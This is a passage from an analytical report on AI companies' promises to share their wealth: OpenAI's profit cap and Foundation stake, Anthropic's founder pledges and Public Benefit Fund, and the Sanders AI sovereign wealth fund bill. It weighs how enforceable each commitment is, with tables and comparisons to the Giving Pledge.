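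The Windfall Trust grew out of the clause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, described the idea as a fund that would belong to all of humanity, started with money from AI companies. The Trust has since moved towards government policy. Yelizarova called the original clause "likely insufficient for today's landscape", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. She suggested public stakes in AI companies, taxes on profits from AI, and a charge that large companies replacing many workers would have to pay to keep their access to the best systems.

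Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a catalogue of policies for governments facing mass job losses. In August 2026 the Trust was among 14 projects that shared $1 million in grants from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The money will help the Trust run working groups of economists and policy experts in several countries. Funding research into how its gains might be shared costs OpenAI far less than a binding promise to share them would.

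Unlike the Windfall Clause, Sanders's bill would charge the biggest AI companies a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares that would go into a public fund, according to Santens, in *A Tax System Built on Labor*. The fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year. If it spent 3 percent of its value annually, as Norway's fund does, it would need about $11 trillion in shares to pay 340 million people that much. The companies would then have to be worth more than $22 trillion.

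A fund that already held the shares wouldn't have to sue for its money when the profits came, though a later government could still sell the shares or cut the payments, as Alaska's did. But the owners would lose half their companies at once, while the Windfall Clause might never cost them anything. The bill would also give the fund seats on the companies' boards, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. A founder who could accept the Windfall Clause because it leaves control alone would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the bill.

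## What AI developers have promised and who can hold them to it

No leading AI company has signed the Windfall Clause, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises of their own, and some of the money behind them now exists. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Years earlier, its founders had promised to give away most of their shares.

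The harder a promise is to take back, the more credible it is. Five questions help to judge this:

- Has the asset left the hands of whoever made the promise?
- Who can reverse it?
- Does a rule fix the amount, or does somebody decide it later?
- Can an outsider enforce it?
- Would it survive a stock market listing or a change of control?

The answers have mattered in Alaska, where the constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the dividend, and politicians have cut the dividend.

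### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap would cost nothing unless the company became enormously profitable.

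OpenAI loosened its cap on investors' returns before anyone had reached it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. New investors then wanted it removed. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, and the Japanese firm SoftBank could sharply reduce its 2025 investment if the restructuring didn't happen.

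In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. In May, Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also got a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

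Whether the charity gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits would have allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total (the real figure isn't public). The table leaves out the warrant and any later sales of new shares.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
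| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better for the charity than the cap if OpenAI does moderately well. But the cap was meant to share the gains if AI produced enormous wealth, and the charity gave up most of the money it would have received in that case. The warrant would recover some of it, though OpenAI has described the extra shares only as "significant".

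Outsiders had some influence over the plan. State attorneys general supervise American charities, and those of California and Delaware examined it for about a year. OpenAI had first intended to end the charity's control of the company, but dropped that idea after talking to the attorneys general. They didn't insist on keeping the cap. Elon Musk, an early donor, asked a federal court to stop the conversion, and the judge refused in March 2025.

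Directors' legal control also proved weaker than it looked when people with much more money at stake opposed their decisions. The charity's directors used their right to fire Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave, many of them about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and he was back within days. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to an independent board that would protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and Unilever's shares fell by 8 percent in a week. Unilever then sold the Israeli business over the board's objections.

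### What OpenAI offers now

The Foundation's stake is a much firmer promise than the cap was, because a separate legal owner already holds the shares. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so those who would have to press the charity's claims against the company were also running it. No rule sets how much the Foundation must spend each year. It has made a first commitment of $25 billion, with no deadline, mainly for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. Its percentage stake shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others.

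OpenAI's 2026 proposals are looser. The government would have to create the national wealth fund that OpenAI suggested in April. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the July talks about public ownership as being at an early stage. Altman suggested that all the leading AI companies should contribute, which is fairer to OpenAI's shareholders but would let any rival block the plan by refusing.

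### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's seven founders promised when they started the company to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. If $112 billion is 80 percent of their shares, the founders hold $140 billion in total and would keep about $4 billion each on average.

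Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is part of how the founders think the company should be run. But the pledge is a personal one, and accounts of it include no deadline or list of recipients. The founders probably still hold most of the shares.

Anthropic's founders can give away the money without giving up control, because their power doesn't depend mainly on the shares they have promised to give. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with regulators before listing. Buffett similarly separated money from control when he gave away Berkshire stock that carried few votes.

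Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches their pledges. About half the staff take part, and the match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compared the company's public statements with its S-1. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard reported, so it is too early to know how much charities will receive.

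The newest promise is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced on October 18 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund received 846,840,960 shares, or 5 percent of the company before the listing, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic calculated that the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme together dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good. The founders' part is about 8 percent of the company, which leaves about 7 percent for the staff pledges and the match. At the offer price, the 20 percent is worth about $280 billion, nearly three times what the backers of Proposition 40 hoped to raise from California's billionaires.

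### Who controls the Anthropic fund

Anthropic has moved its own shares to the fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Nobody outside Anthropic has received anything yet, and the other shareholders won't bear the cost until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. The S-1, as quoted by Token Runner, gives Anthropic's board the decision on payouts until the board approves a separate governance structure. In October, Anthropic promised more detail on that structure within months.

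A private foundation would have been a stricter choice. American law requires foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets a year and prevents donors from taking the money back. Anthropic chose a company because it wanted to be able to move between forms of giving, including "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. This is a serious reason, because an ordinary charity would find it hard to send money to people who aren't poor. But the same flexibility would allow a later board to spend very little. Anthropic has said it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, though Token Runner found no such commitment in the S-1.

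It is also unclear how the company approved the fund. In its announcement, Anthropic said the 5 percent was "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, its S-1 described the shares as already contributed, and Token Runner found no mention of a vote. Stockholders may have approved the fund in writing during those eight days, as Delaware law allows them to do without a meeting.

Each time Anthropic's share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, the board may add up to 2 percent more of the company to the fund. The price must have closed above the new milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief spike doesn't count.

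| Share price | Company's value | Largest possible stake | Value of that stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (the offer price) | $1.5 trillion | 5% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $2.25 trillion | 7% | $160 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 9% | $300 billion |
| $280.13 | $5.1 trillion | 11% | $560 billion |

Of the promises here, this one is closest to what the optimists predict, because the share given away rises as the owners get richer. But it rises slowly. Senator Sanders's bill would take 50 percent at once, while the fund would reach 50 percent only after 23 steps, when Anthropic's share price would be more than 11,000 times its offer price. The board may also skip any step.

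The most promising check on Anthropic's board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could commit it to safety and responsibility while earning profits for investors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors and that the founders' special share is enough to elect the other three. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They could replace directors who left the fund unused, which is more than outsiders can do at most companies.

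But the trustees choose directors and don't decide payments. Anthropic's 2023 design also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The people the fund is supposed to help can't sue, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding ($2 million of stock is enough in a listed company) sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its duty to balance profit against the public good. Most shareholders would be richer if the fund gave less.

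Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, said he was hopeful but would not "get too excited" until he saw evidence of what was happening (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

None of the other three large American developers appears to have promised the public a share of its AI profits. Google's founders made a more general promise before the company went public in 2004, telling investors that they intended to devote about 1 percent of its equity and profits "in some form" to philanthropy. Google then set up most of this work as a division of the company rather than a charity, for much the same reasons Anthropic gave in 2026. One percent of the profit of Alphabet, Google's parent, would have been about $1.3 billion in 2025. Whether Google gives that much depends on whether free advertising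 and employees' time count, which Google itself decides.

Meta's promise comes from Mark Zuckerberg personally. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives, through a limited liability company that they control. Facebook told investors at the same time that he intended to keep his majority of the votes. The company later planned a new class of non-voting shares so that he could give away stock and keep control, but it dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

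SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, has made no comparable promise, although Musk often talks about universal high income. xAI was originally a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024.

| Promise | Has the asset left? | Who can reverse it? | Does a rule fix the amount? | Can an outsider enforce it? | Does it survive a listing or new owners? |
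|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap, 2019 | No | OpenAI and its investors | Yes, but OpenAI loosened it | Attorneys general could have tried | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake, 2025 | Yes | The Foundation's board, under state supervision | The stake, but not the spending | Attorneys general | Probably, though new shares dilute it |
| OpenAI's 5% public stake, 2026 | No, only talks | OpenAI | No | No | Unknown |
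| Anthropic founders' 80% | Mostly not | Each founder | Yes, without a deadline | Probably not | Yes, because it is personal |
| Anthropic staff pledges and match | Partly | Depends on the agreements | Yes | Depends on the agreements | Yes so far |
| Anthropic's fund, 2026 | No, a subsidiary holds it | Anthropic's board | The first 5%, but not the additions | Only indirectly, through the Trust | It survived the listing, but a buyer would control it |
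| Google's 1%, 2004 | Partly | Google | Loosely | No | Yes, on Google's terms |
| Zuckerberg's 99%, 2015 | Partly | Zuckerberg and Chan | Yes, over their lifetimes | No | Yes, because it is personal |
| SpaceX | No promise | | | | |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the most enforceable of these commitments, mainly because charity law gives public officials a reason and a right to intervene. The stake exists because OpenAI started as a charity, so founders of ordinary companies are unlikely to copy it. Anthropic's seven founders have promised a far larger share of their own wealth than anyone at OpenAI has, but whether they pay depends on them.

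### How billionaires have kept an earlier pledge

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The organisers call it a moral commitment rather than a contract. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed, including Zuckerberg, Musk and, in 2024, Altman.

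In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing Washington think tank, counted 57 American individuals and couples who had signed the Giving Pledge in 2010. Thirty-two of them were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen 166 percent after inflation. Only one living couple from that group, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth. Of 22 American signatories who had died, eight had kept the pledge.

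The 36 percent figure is the fairest measure, since the living still have time to give. The Giving Pledge called the report misleading and its data incomplete. Estates can take years to settle, and people don't have to publish what they give, so the true rate may be higher.

Defenders also point out that fortunes have grown faster than their owners could sensibly give them away. Suppose somebody with $10 billion earns 6 percent a year and gives away 3 percent of the fortune every year. After 20 years they will have given away about $8 billion and will own about $18 billion. Critics could rightly object that a billionaire who promised to give half away had become 80 percent richer, though defenders could rightly point to the $8 billion in gifts. Whether the donor kept the pledge would then depend on how much they left to charity in their will.

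The institute estimated that the 2010 signatories had given $206 billion, about four-fifths of it to private foundations. Donors can't take this money back, but they and their families often run the foundations, which can spend it slowly. Musk's foundation distributed $421 million less in 2023 than the law required, according to The New York Times. Signatories can also change their minds. Peter Thiel said in 2025 that he had urged Musk to withdraw because the money would otherwise go to left-wing charities.

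Anthropic's founders set themselves a higher target, and colleagues who have made their own pledges will notice if they miss it. But their pledge has the same weakness as the older one, which is that it has no deadline.

### The Sanders bill

The companies made their latest offers while Congress faced a much larger demand. Senator Bernie Sanders previewed his 50 percent stock tax in the Senate on June 1, 2026, Thomson Reuters reported. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public the same day, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

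The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including those that build data centres or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). That would be hard for Google, which has built AI into its search engine. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from candidates supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

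Sanders expected the fund to be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. It would pay out 5 percent a year, well above Norway's 3 percent. If the whole payout went to citizens, each American would get about $1,000 a year.

Sanders wants the fund to give the public the power to slow AI down as well as money, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* justifies the tax partly with Altman's remark that AI models learned from humanity's "collective experience". A law like this would do well on four of the five tests, because it would move the shares, fix the amount, give the public a claim that survives a listing, and let citizens defend that claim through Congress and the courts. Only a later Congress could reverse it, as with any tax. But the bill is unlikely to become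 law under Republicans, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

| Date | What the companies did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI capped its investors' returns | Little political pressure on AI companies |
| 2021 | Anthropic's founders pledged 80% of their shares | Little political pressure on AI companies |
| October 2025 | OpenAI replaced the cap with the Foundation's stake | Two attorneys general had reviewed the plan |
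| April 2026 | OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund | Supporters were preparing California's billionaire tax |
| June 2026 | Anthropic filed to list | Sanders published his bill, and the government restricted Anthropic's models |
| July 2026 | Newspapers reported OpenAI's talks about a 5% public stake | The government had just lifted the restrictions |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announced its fund | California's vote was 16 days away |
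| November 2026 | Anthropic listed its shares | California had just rejected the tax |

### Pressure, abundance or conviction

Pressure is the explanation that best fits the 2026 offers. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, linked Anthropic's fund to its coming stock market listing and to the public's increasingly negative reactions to AI. Both companies also chose the same figure, 5 percent, in Altman's reported proposal in July and Anthropic's in October.

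The Sanders bill alone can't explain offers of that size, though. If a company gives away 5 percent to avoid losing 50 percent, the gift pays for itself only if it makes the bill at least ten percentage points less likely to pass. Few people thought its chances were anywhere near ten percent in 2026. A smaller reduction would be enough if the gift also earns goodwill from regulators, customers and staff, or if the company can keep the shares for years and decide later how much to give.

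The listing is a simpler explanation for the timing of Anthropic's fund. Before a listing, a company needs only a fairly small group of owners to agree. People who bought shares at $83 could read about the fund first and pay less if they disliked it. Creating the fund a year later would have taken something from millions of new shareholders who hadn't expected it, and some would probably have sued.

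Conviction is the obvious explanation for the promises of 2019 and 2021, though they were also easier to make while the money was unlikely. Neither pressure nor the listing can explain promises made at a time when hardly any politician was thinking about AI profits. OpenAI dropped its cap once the money became likely, whereas the Anthropic founders' pledge has so far remained in place as the company's value has risen to $1.5 trillion. The difference may be who pays. The cap limited what outside investors could earn, and OpenAI needed those investors. Only the founders give up money under their pledge, so investors had no reason to ask them to drop it.

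Abundance explains less about why Anthropic's founders are willing to give. Keeping $4 billion each must make it easier to give away the rest, and their wealth is why the gifts are so large. But Sergey Brin is far richer than any of them, and he spent $102 million to defeat a 5 percent tax while they were promising to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If abundance alone made people willing to share, he should have been more willing than they were. The founders also decided to give before they were rich, which suggests that they had other reasons.

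Pollard and Grantham-Philips noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled who would choose the beneficiaries. A larger gap is that Anthropic's pledges cover only about a fifth of its shares. Zinner reported that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company's outstanding stock and Google 13.4 percent. Each owns more of Anthropic than its seven founders together have promised to give away, and neither has made a similar promise about its stake. Unlike the founders' pledges, a tax on AI profits would reach those owners.
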